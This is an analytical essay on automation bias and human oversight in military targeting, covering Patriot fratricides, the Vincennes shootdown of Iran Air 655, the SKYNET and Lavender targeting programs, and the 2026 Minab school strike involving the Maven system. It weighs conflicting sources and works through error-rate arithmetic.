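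This check failed on 2 April, the date The Register (2004) gives for the loss of the F/A-18. The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) explains that pulses from neighbouring Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when the radars followed the same aircraft.

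The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare them. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker in the last stage of flight and destroys a target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker locked on to the F/A-18 instead.

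An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and he doubts the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

Over-trust explains this case less well than it explains the Tornado shootdown. The false track did prompt the order, but the director still seems to have wanted to decide himself whether to fire. He either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. A prominent warning that "ready" now meant "fire" might have corrected this mistake, but an explanation of how the computer had classified the track would not have.

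In a third incident, two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, causing no casualties. Ding reports that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

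Patriot shot down two of these aircraft, only one for every 20,500 sorties. But it engaged just eleven targets, nine of them real missiles, so 18% of its engagements were mistakes. Ding gives a figure of 25%, but he includes the F-16, although no Patriot fired at it.

The base rate explains how both figures can be true. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had still shot down two friendly aircraft, only about 0.2% of its engagements would have been mistakes. The board thought that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic protocol and operators who trusted the software, but that this approach did not suit Iraq. Patriot was not assigned to shoot down enemy aircraft in that war, though it was allowed to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles.

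The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agrees that crews need to intervene, but he doubts they can do it reliably. A general asked him how to keep people vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's experience, people are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. They have less to do from moment to moment, lose track of the wider situation, and are then slow to take over. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if someone is sitting at the controls.

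After 1991 the Army reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews. Its own inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns criticised the training for "rote drills" that left little room for critical thinking. An officer on the investigating team told Hawley that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is the source for this remark, which vindicates him, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had taught crews to trust the system.

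The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that such incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

### Flight 655

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many objects by radar and displays them to a team in the ship's combat information centre. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. The Airbus was in the air for seven minutes, and Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes after learning of the possible threat to decide whether to fire.

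The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes why the crew were suspicious. Intelligence had warned of an unusual attack around 4 July, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. The aircraft had taken off 27 minutes after any scheduled airline departure, was heading straight for the ship, and did not answer radio warnings.

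The ship was receiving a reply in IFF Mode III, which both airliners and military aircraft can send. Then an operator's equipment showed a Mode II code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, and he announced that the contact was an F-14. The Airbus was not sending that code. The operator had set his equipment to query the area around Bandar Abbas, and the queried area did not automatically follow the aircraft as it moved away, so the Mode II reply may have come from another aircraft. One officer suggested it could be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 label.

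Rogers received correct altitudes until the Airbus was about 15 nautical miles away. The crew member who coordinated tactical information then reported that it was descending, which suggested an attack. The Airbus was climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when Rogers ordered his crew to fire. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and his decision.

### What Aegis did and did not identify

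Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2018 article in a naval magazine, write that Aegis worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, says instead that Aegis wrongly identified the aircraft as a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much.

The Navy's investigation contradicts both versions. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of it that Aegis had performed as designed and collected accurate data, but was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The contact's first label was "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew changed this to F-14. Aegis supplied altitudes that showed a climb, and a person had to infer the type of aircraft from these and other clues.

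Crowe also argued that the crew's errors had not been critical, because without them Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that he had to treat as hostile. This argument deserves some scepticism, because Crowe had initially told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The investigators found that it had been climbing inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

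The frigate USS Sides provides better evidence against Crowe's argument. Its captain, David Carlson, was tracking the same aircraft. He illuminated it with his missile radar, which would probably have made a military pilot react, but the aircraft did not. He also detected no emissions typical of an F-14, and his radar showed a steady climb, so he concluded that it was an airliner. Rogers had a harder job because he was directing a gun battle at the time, but the information needed to identify the aircraft correctly was available on a less advanced ship.

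Carlson did not pass on his conclusion. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, he assumed that the Aegis radar gave the Vincennes a better picture than he had. He relied on a system whose screens he could not see and on a crew who were misreading them. People often cite this case as an example of too little trust in a machine, but it also includes an error of too much trust.

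### Why the crew reported a descent

Crowe called the altitude report the most puzzling mistake. Three other team members supported the report, though perhaps not independently, but the investigators could not reconcile it with the recorded data.

A later reconstruction by Kristen Dotterway, a Navy captain, offers an explanation. Aegis had given the airliner the track number 4474, while the Sides had entered it as 4131. The system apparently recognised the two tracks as the same object and kept 4131. It did not alert the operators that the airliner's number had changed. It then assigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, someone answered that it was descending at 450 knots. If this reconstruction is right, that answer correctly described the Navy aircraft rather than the airliner.

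Another possibility is that someone mistook the falling distance to the aircraft for a falling altitude. The display made this mistake easier because it did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to work that out by comparing altitudes from different moments, either in their heads, on a scratch pad or with a calculator. Rogers and his assistants also had to look back and forth between displays for vital data, which Crowe recommended putting on the large screen.

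The investigators at the time favoured a psychological explanation, that the crew expected an attack and unconsciously interpreted the evidence to fit that expectation. Later studies put more weight on information overload and poor displays. Expectation and a bad display could easily have combined, since people are less likely to recheck a number that confirms what they fear.

In none of these explanations did a crew member see that Aegis showed a climb and decide to disbelieve it. It is therefore fair to say that the crew "misread" the system, but not that they "overrode" it. If the track numbers did change, even "misread" is too harsh on whoever answered Rogers.

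### Does Army and Navy practice explain the difference?

Aegis and Patriot can both identify and fire at targets without human action, so Kahn and colleagues use them to compare how the Army and the Navy handled similar automation. They conclude that the Army favoured the system's decisions, while the Navy favoured its people's decisions.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Guidance from 2002 makes automatic engagement the default | Crews can switch on separate automatic rules for IFF queries, identification and firing |
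| Training | Rote drills, with an emphasis on speed and trust | A 1991 manual warns that IFF equipment may malfunction |
| Crew authority | Operators can halt a launch but tended to accept the system's classification | Several qualified sailors help identify a track, even when the system is in an autonomous mode |

The comparison explains the Tornado shootdown reasonably well, because the Army had told the crew to trust the system and they did. It explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well, because commanders had already become warier of the system and the fatal order came through the check they had added.

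The evidence is weaker for the Vincennes, because the Navy manual dates from three years after the shootdown and cannot show what the crew had learned by 1988. Under the manual, sailors who are short of time and cannot get the correct IFF reply must assume that the contact is an enemy. Patriot's software applied much the same rule to the Tornado. Putting people in charge of identification makes little difference if they have to follow the same rule as the computer.

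Both services had prepared their crews for a different kind of war. A former captain of an Aegis cruiser told the Los Angeles Times, in *Iran Air Incident*, that the Navy's preoccupation with fighting the Soviet Union had prepared sailors poorly for a gulf full of commercial traffic. Both crews also believed they were defending themselves. After an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, American captains in the Gulf had new instructions allowing them to shoot first.

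Kahn and colleagues say that neither approach eliminates accidents, and their cases support that. The cases do not show which approach is safer, because nobody has counted how often crews under each one judged ambiguous tracks correctly. Researchers also cannot use three shootdowns to separate the effects of training from those of stress or bad displays. That requires controlled experiments, such as the one with 9,000 people that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

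Ding thinks the comparison starts too late, with crews who already had a badly designed system. In the mid-1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, argued for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Jaffe had used similar systems on ships in the Vietnam War. He recalls that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting of a few hours. Under this way of buying software, operators didn't use a system in earnest until it was too late to change its basic design.

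The Patriot's history fits the same pattern. Operational tests had shown that the system might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in operators' training. In the 1991 war, a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran caused a Patriot to miss a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

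This is good evidence that the people who could have fixed known faults were too far from the people who had to work with those faults, but weaker evidence that the buying process was the main cause. Ding chose three accidents and one success, and the successful system, flight-planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, did not have to tell friend from enemy. Other ships also used the same Aegis design for years, so the missing altitude trend cannot by itself explain why the Vincennes fired. The missing trend does suggest that the official investigation was too narrow. Ding counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the investigation's 153-page report and none to RCA.

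## Software that scores people as militants: SKYNET in Pakistan and Lavender in Gaza

The Patriot and Aegis crews were trying to identify objects in the sky, and investigators could later establish what each object was. It is much harder to verify whether a person belongs to an armed group, sometimes even afterwards. Around 2012 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tested SKYNET, a program for finding al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistani phone records. Israeli intelligence officers say they used a program called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Israel's military denies having a system that predicts whether someone is a terrorist.

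Critics have accused both programs of getting innocent people killed. No public evidence connects SKYNET to any death. Officers describe many deaths in connection with Lavender, and the main dispute is whether the officers trusted the machine too much or their commanders knew it made mistakes and accepted them.

### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

Most public information about SKYNET comes from NSA slides dated June 2012 (*SKYNET*, 2015), which Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept (2015) published. NSA analysts knew of a handful of couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders and wanted to find other people who used phones in similar ways. They searched about 55 million "selectors" (identifiers such as phone numbers) that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The records showed where a phone had been and which numbers it had contacted, but not what anyone said.

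The analysts calculated 80 features for each selector from these records. Couriers' phones, for example, connected to more cell towers than typical Pakistani phones because couriers travelled more. Other features in the NSA's documents included frequent SIM card changes, overnight trips and only receiving calls.

The analysts' first method averaged the couriers' features and looked for phones close to that average. When they set it to find half of the couriers, it also flagged at least 20% of the other phones. They got much better results from a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone used more than a certain number of towers in a week. The training software chooses the questions and cut-offs that best separate known couriers from everyone else. It builds each tree from a different random sample of the data,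 so that the trees make different mistakes, and then combines their outputs into a score. It is hard to trace how hundreds of trees produced a score, even though each tree is easy to read.

The analysts had only seven known courier phones. They set aside one at a time, trained the forest on the other six, and tested whether it could pick out the seventh from 100,000 random selectors, all of which they assumed to be innocent. The forest found half the couriers and wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random selectors. The analysts then collected more phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier" and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. After they added these to the training data, the false-positive rate fell to 0.008%.

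The data scientist Patrick Ball told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method, but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation inadequate. The detection rate of one half was based on only seven couriers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 80%. The NSA had also already found those seven, and other couriers may have behaved differently. Because the analysts chose the additional phones partly by how they travelled, the forest was partly trained on the analysts' idea of suspicious travel.

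### 99,000 wrong flags, or 4,400

A false-positive rate of 0.008% sounds tiny, but the NSA was searching a very large number of phones:

55,000,000 × 0.18% = 99,000 wrong flags

55,000,000 × 0.008% = 4,400 wrong flags

The widely quoted totals are therefore arithmetically correct, but they count phone identifiers, and someone who keeps changing SIM cards has several. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist* gives the first total. The NSA never scored Pakistan's whole population of about 192 million, so applying 0.008% to it, which gives roughly 15,000, is a mistake.

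The share of correct flags depends on how many couriers there were, which nobody outside the NSA knows and the NSA probably didn't know either. Suppose 100 of the 55 million selectors belonged to couriers. The forest would find 50 of them. By the true-alarm formula, about 1% of its flags would be correct at the lower false-positive rate and about 0.05% at the higher one. If 1,000 selectors belonged to couriers, about 10% of flags would be correct at the lower rate.

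These results would be a terrible basis for killing anyone, but they could help an analyst decide which phones to examine next. With 100 courier phones in the data, a phone picked at random would have a 1 in 550,000 chance of being one of them, while a phone flagged by the better version of the random forest would have a chance of about 1 in 90.

An agency also doesn't have to act on every flag. The NSA's analysts found that 21 of the 500 highest scores belonged to phones already under surveillance, when a random 500 would have included less than one. They took this to mean they were "on the right track". It does suggest that the model was finding the sort of people who interested the NSA, but those people were not all couriers. The Intercept noted that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's own spy agency and someone identified only as "Sikh Extremist". The slides don't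 show who the other 479 were.

### Why a journalist scored so high

The analysts thought that the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. On their slide, they labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and noted that he worked for Al Jazeera. Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group.

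The forest's result is not surprising, because the analysts had asked for phones that were used like couriers' phones, and Zaidan's probably was. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received his taped messages for broadcast. He also travelled to meet militants and called people who knew them. Phone records don't show why a person travels, so a reporter who carries tapes from al-Qaeda can look very much like a courier who carries its letters.

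People, rather than SKYNET, seem to have made the claim that Zaidan belonged to al-Qaeda. The slide gave his US terrorism watch list number, which suggests that the government had a file on him before SKYNET scored his phone. The slides offer no evidence for the designation, and letters from bin Laden's compound suggest that he was not a member. In 2010 bin Laden discussed a documentary that Zaidan was planning and told his deputies not to get involved in how it was run. He also worried that the United States might be tracking Zaidan to find al-Qaeda.

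The presentation used Zaidan to demonstrate what SKYNET could do. If the contacts that made his phone score highly had also put him on the watch list, the score added little new evidence against him. An analyst who already believed he belonged to al-Qaeda could easily have taken the score as confirmation.

### No established link to strikes

The NSA slides do not support the claim in the title of *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016), which Gorilla Radio Blog helped to spread by reposting an Ars Technica article. The slides describe an experiment with preliminary results and much work left to do, and they do not mention strikes. A second NSA presentation lists the courier models as one of many tools for analysing travel and phone use. A courier was also more useful alive, at least for a while. The CIA found bin Laden's hiding place by following one,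 partly through the courier's phone calls.

This does not rule out a connection. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about SKYNET. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt* says such a program probably did not select targets by itself, and was more likely one of several sources for the people who did. It is not publicly known whether they used the program, how much weight they gave it, or whether the NSA later improved or dropped it.

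Zaidan sued the US government in 2017, arguing that SKYNET's result had put him on a US kill list. In *Zaidan v. Trump*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had to accept his factual allegations as true at that stage, but not inferences that the facts didn't support. According to Midpage's case summary, *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018), the court found the inference from SKYNET to a kill list too speculative. It did not decide whether he was on such a list.

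### How Lavender produced names

The evidence on Lavender is mostly testimony. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with its sister publication Local Call, relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. It does not name them, and describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel.

The officers said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Developers had trained it on data about known members, and it searched the rest of the population for people with similar characteristics. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, appeared in Hamas files, or often changed their address and phone number.

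Frequent moves may have become a much less informative feature once the war began. The military developed Lavender in 2020, when they were relatively unusual. After October 2023, hundreds of thousands of civilians fled their homes, and one of +972's sources said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war. If nobody adjusted for this distribution shift, it would have made ordinary refugees look more like militants.

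Officers set a threshold score above which a person became a potential target. An officer whom +972 calls B. said that Lavender produced 37,000 names at its peak, but that the number changed constantly because it depended on "where you set the bar". On days when the military ran short of targets, it attacked people with lower scores. B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets. When the threshold was low, the list included many police officers and civil defence workers. An officer who had worked with Lavender's developers said that they had included civil defence workers in the training data as examples of Hamas operatives, which would have made the system more likely to wrongly flag them.

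The 37,000 figure counts names on the list, not people killed or strikes. Officers still had to locate a person before a strike, often with a tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" that alerted them when someone on the list came home. One officer said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, nominates buildings and other structures that the army says militants use. It is a separate system from Lavender, and none of the figures below measures Lavender's use. The Post describes software that searched satellite images for a fabric that Hamas used to hide buried rockets, and did a week's work in 30 minutes. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had produced 50 targets a year in Gaza before Gospel, and that Gospel produced 100 a day. In November 2023 the military announced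 that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) reports that the military had struck more than 22,000 by mid-December.

The Post reports that estimates from various algorithms fed into Gospel, so Lavender and Gospel were connected. But their errors differ in how they can be checked, because an analyst can look for a tunnel entrance in another photograph but can't tell from a photograph whether a man belongs to Hamas.

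### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that they do not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. They described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said it did not contain a list of operatives whom officers could attack. They also said their directives require analysts to check independently that each target is lawful and to assess the expected harm to civilians.

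The first part of this denial is hard to reconcile with what an Israeli officer said before the war. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of an AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a system that learned the features of known militants and found "dangerous people" who resembled them. He said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, that the military had used the system in Gaza in May 2021, and that people made the final decisions. +972 obtained footage of the lecture and its slides.

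The claim about directives is easier to reconcile with the officers' accounts, because an army's written rules can require a thorough check that officers skip, with or without their superiors' permission.

### What 90% accuracy tells a commander

According to +972's sources, intelligence staff tested Lavender about two weeks into the war by manually checking a random sample of several hundred people it had selected. They concluded that it had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name.

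Unlike SKYNET's 0.008%, this figure is the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly, so it already accounts for the base rate. If it held for all 37,000 names, 33,300 would be right and 3,700 wrong. Among Gaza's roughly 2.3 million residents, 3,700 mistakes would mean a false-positive rate of about 0.16%, almost the same as the 0.18% in SKYNET's first random-forest test. In Pakistan that rate would have made nearly every flag wrong. Lavender's lists could be mostly right because tens of thousands of militants lived among 2.3 million people, while al-Qaeda's leaders probably had very few couriers among 55 million phones.

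Sampling error is a minor problem with the 90% figure. If the sample contained 300 people, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points, so a list of 37,000 names would include roughly 2,500 to 5,000 wrong ones.

The moving threshold is a more serious problem, because an accuracy rate measured on a sample applies only to the list the sample came from. Suppose a strict threshold selected 20,000 people, of whom 90% were militants, and officers then lowered it, adding 17,000 people with weaker scores, of whom 60% were militants. The longer list would contain 2,000 + 6,800 = 8,800 mistakes, or 24%. These numbers are invented, and the actual effect could have been smaller or larger. But a commander who lowered the threshold could not assume that the 90% still held, and none of +972's sources described a new check for each new threshold.

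The result also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. A police officer on Hamas's payroll could count as "affiliated" without being a fighter. +972 treats the 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing, but membership in that wing is a narrower category than affiliation with Hamas. If the checkers relied on the same phone records and files as Lavender, they could also have repeated its mistakes.

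Even a correct name may not lead to the right person. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. The officers would follow the phone and bomb that person's home. If Lavender was right about 90% of names and the tracking led to the right man 80% of the time (another invented figure), only 72% of strikes would be aimed at an actual militant, because errors at each step compound.

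A commander can use a 90% figure to estimate how many mistakes a policy will produce, but not to tell which targets are misidentified. International law is unclear on how much doubt is acceptable. As Just Security explains, a protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires armies to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, while the US Defense Department's manual says no such legal presumption exists.

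### Twenty seconds or five hours

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and dealt with dozens a day. He mainly listened to a recording to check that the voice was male. The militant groups' armed wings have no women, so a female voice probably meant a mistake. He thought he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A separate assessment of the expected civilian deaths followed.

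The voice check could catch only some errors. If ten of every 100 names were wrong and half of those belonged to women, the check would remove five and leave a list about 95% right. It would catch fewer if, as B. said, the wrong person was often a militant's son or brother.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) dispute this account in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment*, a study of how cadets respond to machine advice. Citing the Washington Post investigation, they write that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted.

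The Post reported longer reviews, with analysts taking between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation. But that range covers Gospel's recommendations as well as Lavender's, so it does not show how long anyone spent on a suspected junior militant. The Post also found that the military had relaxed its rules for validating Lavender's predictions, requiring two pieces of intelligence from human sources before the war but only one at its start. Some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without any corroboration. Another person told the Post that at certain times officers only had to confirm that the target was male.

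This last detail closely matches what B. told +972. The Post's reporting is therefore good evidence that 20-second reviews were not standard for every target throughout the war, but weak evidence that they never happened. The officers also disagree about how long the practice lasted. In most of +972's account, the army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war and used them for some time afterwards, but one officer said that the army stopped the mass bombing of junior militants after the first week or two to save munitions.

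The number of names alone does not explain why the reviews were so short. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. If all of them had worked on Lavender's list, they could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names in about ten 12-hour shifts. They had other work, so it would have taken longer, but the military could have checked each name for longer by accepting fewer strikes per day.

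### Misunderstanding or accepted error

The officers in +972's account knew the 90% figure and could list the usual reasons for errors. The system's mistakes didn't surprise them, as they probably would have if the officers had simply trusted a machine whose limits they didn't understand. One officer said that mistakes were "treated statistically". Another said that in war it was not worth an intelligence officer's time to verify a junior militant, even at the risk of attacking the wrong person. The army had tested the system before relying on it, and people lowered the threshold when they wanted more targets. On this evidence, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin are right that commanders' choices mattered more than blind trust.

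Two of +972's sources said that in the first weeks of the war officers were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Over 100 strikes, a limit of 15 would have allowed up to 1,500 civilian deaths, while about ten of the strikes would have targeted a wrongly identified man. The limit was a maximum, not a count of actual deaths, and the IDF says that it assesses each strike individually. But if the testimony is accurate, a Lavender that made no errors would have prevented only a small part of the harm that the policy permitted. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that human involvement arguably matters most in choosing the threshold, because a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

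However, commanders could have accepted an error rate without knowing the true one. If they thought they were accepting 10% but a lower threshold or wartime displacement had raised it to 25%, they had made a deliberate choice and also misjudged the system. B. also appeared to trust Lavender, saying that it had "proven itself" and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He described officers checking less as they saw that Lavender was usually right, much as Hawley had observed among Patriot crews.

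Senior commanders may have been in a worse position to judge than B. was. Former officials told the Post that intelligence reports to the leadership did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. An individual analyst could click through to the underlying information, but one former official doubted that even the people preparing the reports always knew which kind of source they were citing. Commanders who don't know that a machine produced a finding cannot adjust for its known weaknesses, such as its trouble with language. Internal audits found that some of the software missed important Arabic slang, and it could not tell a conversation about watermelons from one in which "watermelon" meant a bomb.

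Later reporting has revealed more about the scale of AI use than about its errors. AP (2025) found in internal company data that by March 2024 the Israeli military was using Microsoft and OpenAI's AI nearly 200 times as much as before the October attack. This figure does not show how often Lavender was wrong or how carefully anyone checked it. In December 2025, *How Israel's use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* (Arab News, 2025) still listed human oversight among the unresolved concerns. The military's records of which thresholds it used, and of any checks it made at each one, would largely answer these questions, but they are not public.

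One of the crudest tools in the Post's investigation was transparent. A unit used it to estimate how many civilians would be at risk in a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The unit counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower, used that count to estimate how many people were in the district, and divided the estimate by the number who normally lived there. If the result for a building was 25% or less, the screen showed green and a commander could decide whether to bomb. The calculation left out children without phones and anyone whose battery had died. If three-quarters of a district's residents had left, a building where every family had stayed would still show green. A soldier in the unit understood the formula and was stunned by how simple it was, but his unit had orders to use it.

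## The Minab school strike and the Maven targeting system, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, an American attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military's target database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's paramilitary force, although the military already held information that could have corrected the label. The error concerned a building, whereas Lavender's reported errors were wrong judgements about people.

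Planners had used the Maven Smart System to prepare the day's targets, and critics soon blamed AI. The fullest account comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, which The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises in detail. Bloomberg drew on more than two dozen current and former US officials, including people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported in Newsweek that the Pentagon had not released the inquiry's findings by 26 November, and no release was reported in the first days of December. Most of what is known about the military's decisions therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

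### What Maven did in Iran

Much of Maven is ordinary software for gathering records and planning strikes. Its machine-learning parts include vision models and language models such as Claude. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can also suggest targets.

Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The two accounts may differ less than they appear to, since a point of interest can become a target once an officer accepts it.

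On either account, the Minab site could have become a target without Claude finding it. Former military officials told Albergotti that the IRGC complex would have been a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance, and that it was probably on a list the United States had compiled over decades. They said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Minab site went into Maven with its old label, along with many other sites, and came out as a recommended target for the first day.

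Central Command had already acknowledged using this technology in strikes. Its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that computer vision had helped identify the more than 85 targets that US forces hit in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, calls this the first time the US military publicly acknowledged using the technology in individual strikes.

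The Iran campaign was much larger. According to *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Air Force officer Patricia Brennan for The Washington Institute, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The New Indian Express reports that staff had only days to assess and approve the first thousand targets because negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before the attack.

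Maven helped them work at this speed. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, including judging whether each one fitted the operation's aims. Before the Iran attack, much of this work took minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. But judging more quickly whether a naval base is worth hitting does not establish whether it is still a naval base.

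### How a school kept its military label

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the IRGC base inside one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Images from about 2018 show brightly painted structures, a football field and markings for children's activities. Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings.

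The same attack hit the neighbouring base, which was a military target. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes the school as one of more than 30 with the same name, set up for children of families with close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils had parents who worked on the base, and others came from local families with no such connection.

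In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. Bloomberg's sources said the note described modifications to the site, while a US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. The official's version is more damning, because someone who read only about a new wall and entrance would still have had to work out what the building was for. In both versions, the people developing targets did not know about the school.

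The target database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees it, is years behind schedule in replacing it with an automated system called MARS. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data was 10 or 20 years old. Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. According to New York Times reporting cited by Human Rights Watch (2026), staff reviewed the Minab building several times but did not update its entry, and Central Command officers then used the outdated DIA data to produce the strike coordinates.

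The Times also found that targeting staff had relied on satellite pictures about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images from 2018, which show a football field. The military's pictures may have been older than reported or less detailed, or the people studying them may have seen what the label led them to expect.

In July 2026 CNN reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence, and that commanders had set these aside to move quickly. It is unclear whether this platform was Maven. Much of the intelligence on the opening targets was more than ten years old. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first,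 which left fixed sites such as the Minab compound largely unverified.

An alert about a record's age is a poor guide to whether the record is wrong. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 600 of 1,000 records were overdue for review and ten of those 600 described a building whose use had changed. All ten would carry an alert, but so would 590 correct records, and an officer who dismissed every alert would be right 98% of the time. Officers could easily get into the habit of ignoring such alerts. It was still a bad habit for strikes that the United States had chosen to launch and could plan in advance, because a recent picture of each site would have settled many of the doubts.

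### The checks that missed it

The target passed through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders. Investigators found that confidence in the site's military label stayed high throughout, according to The New Indian Express. As with the light-bulb scanners, extra checks help only if their errors are independent, and these reviewers apparently shared a wrong assumption about the site.

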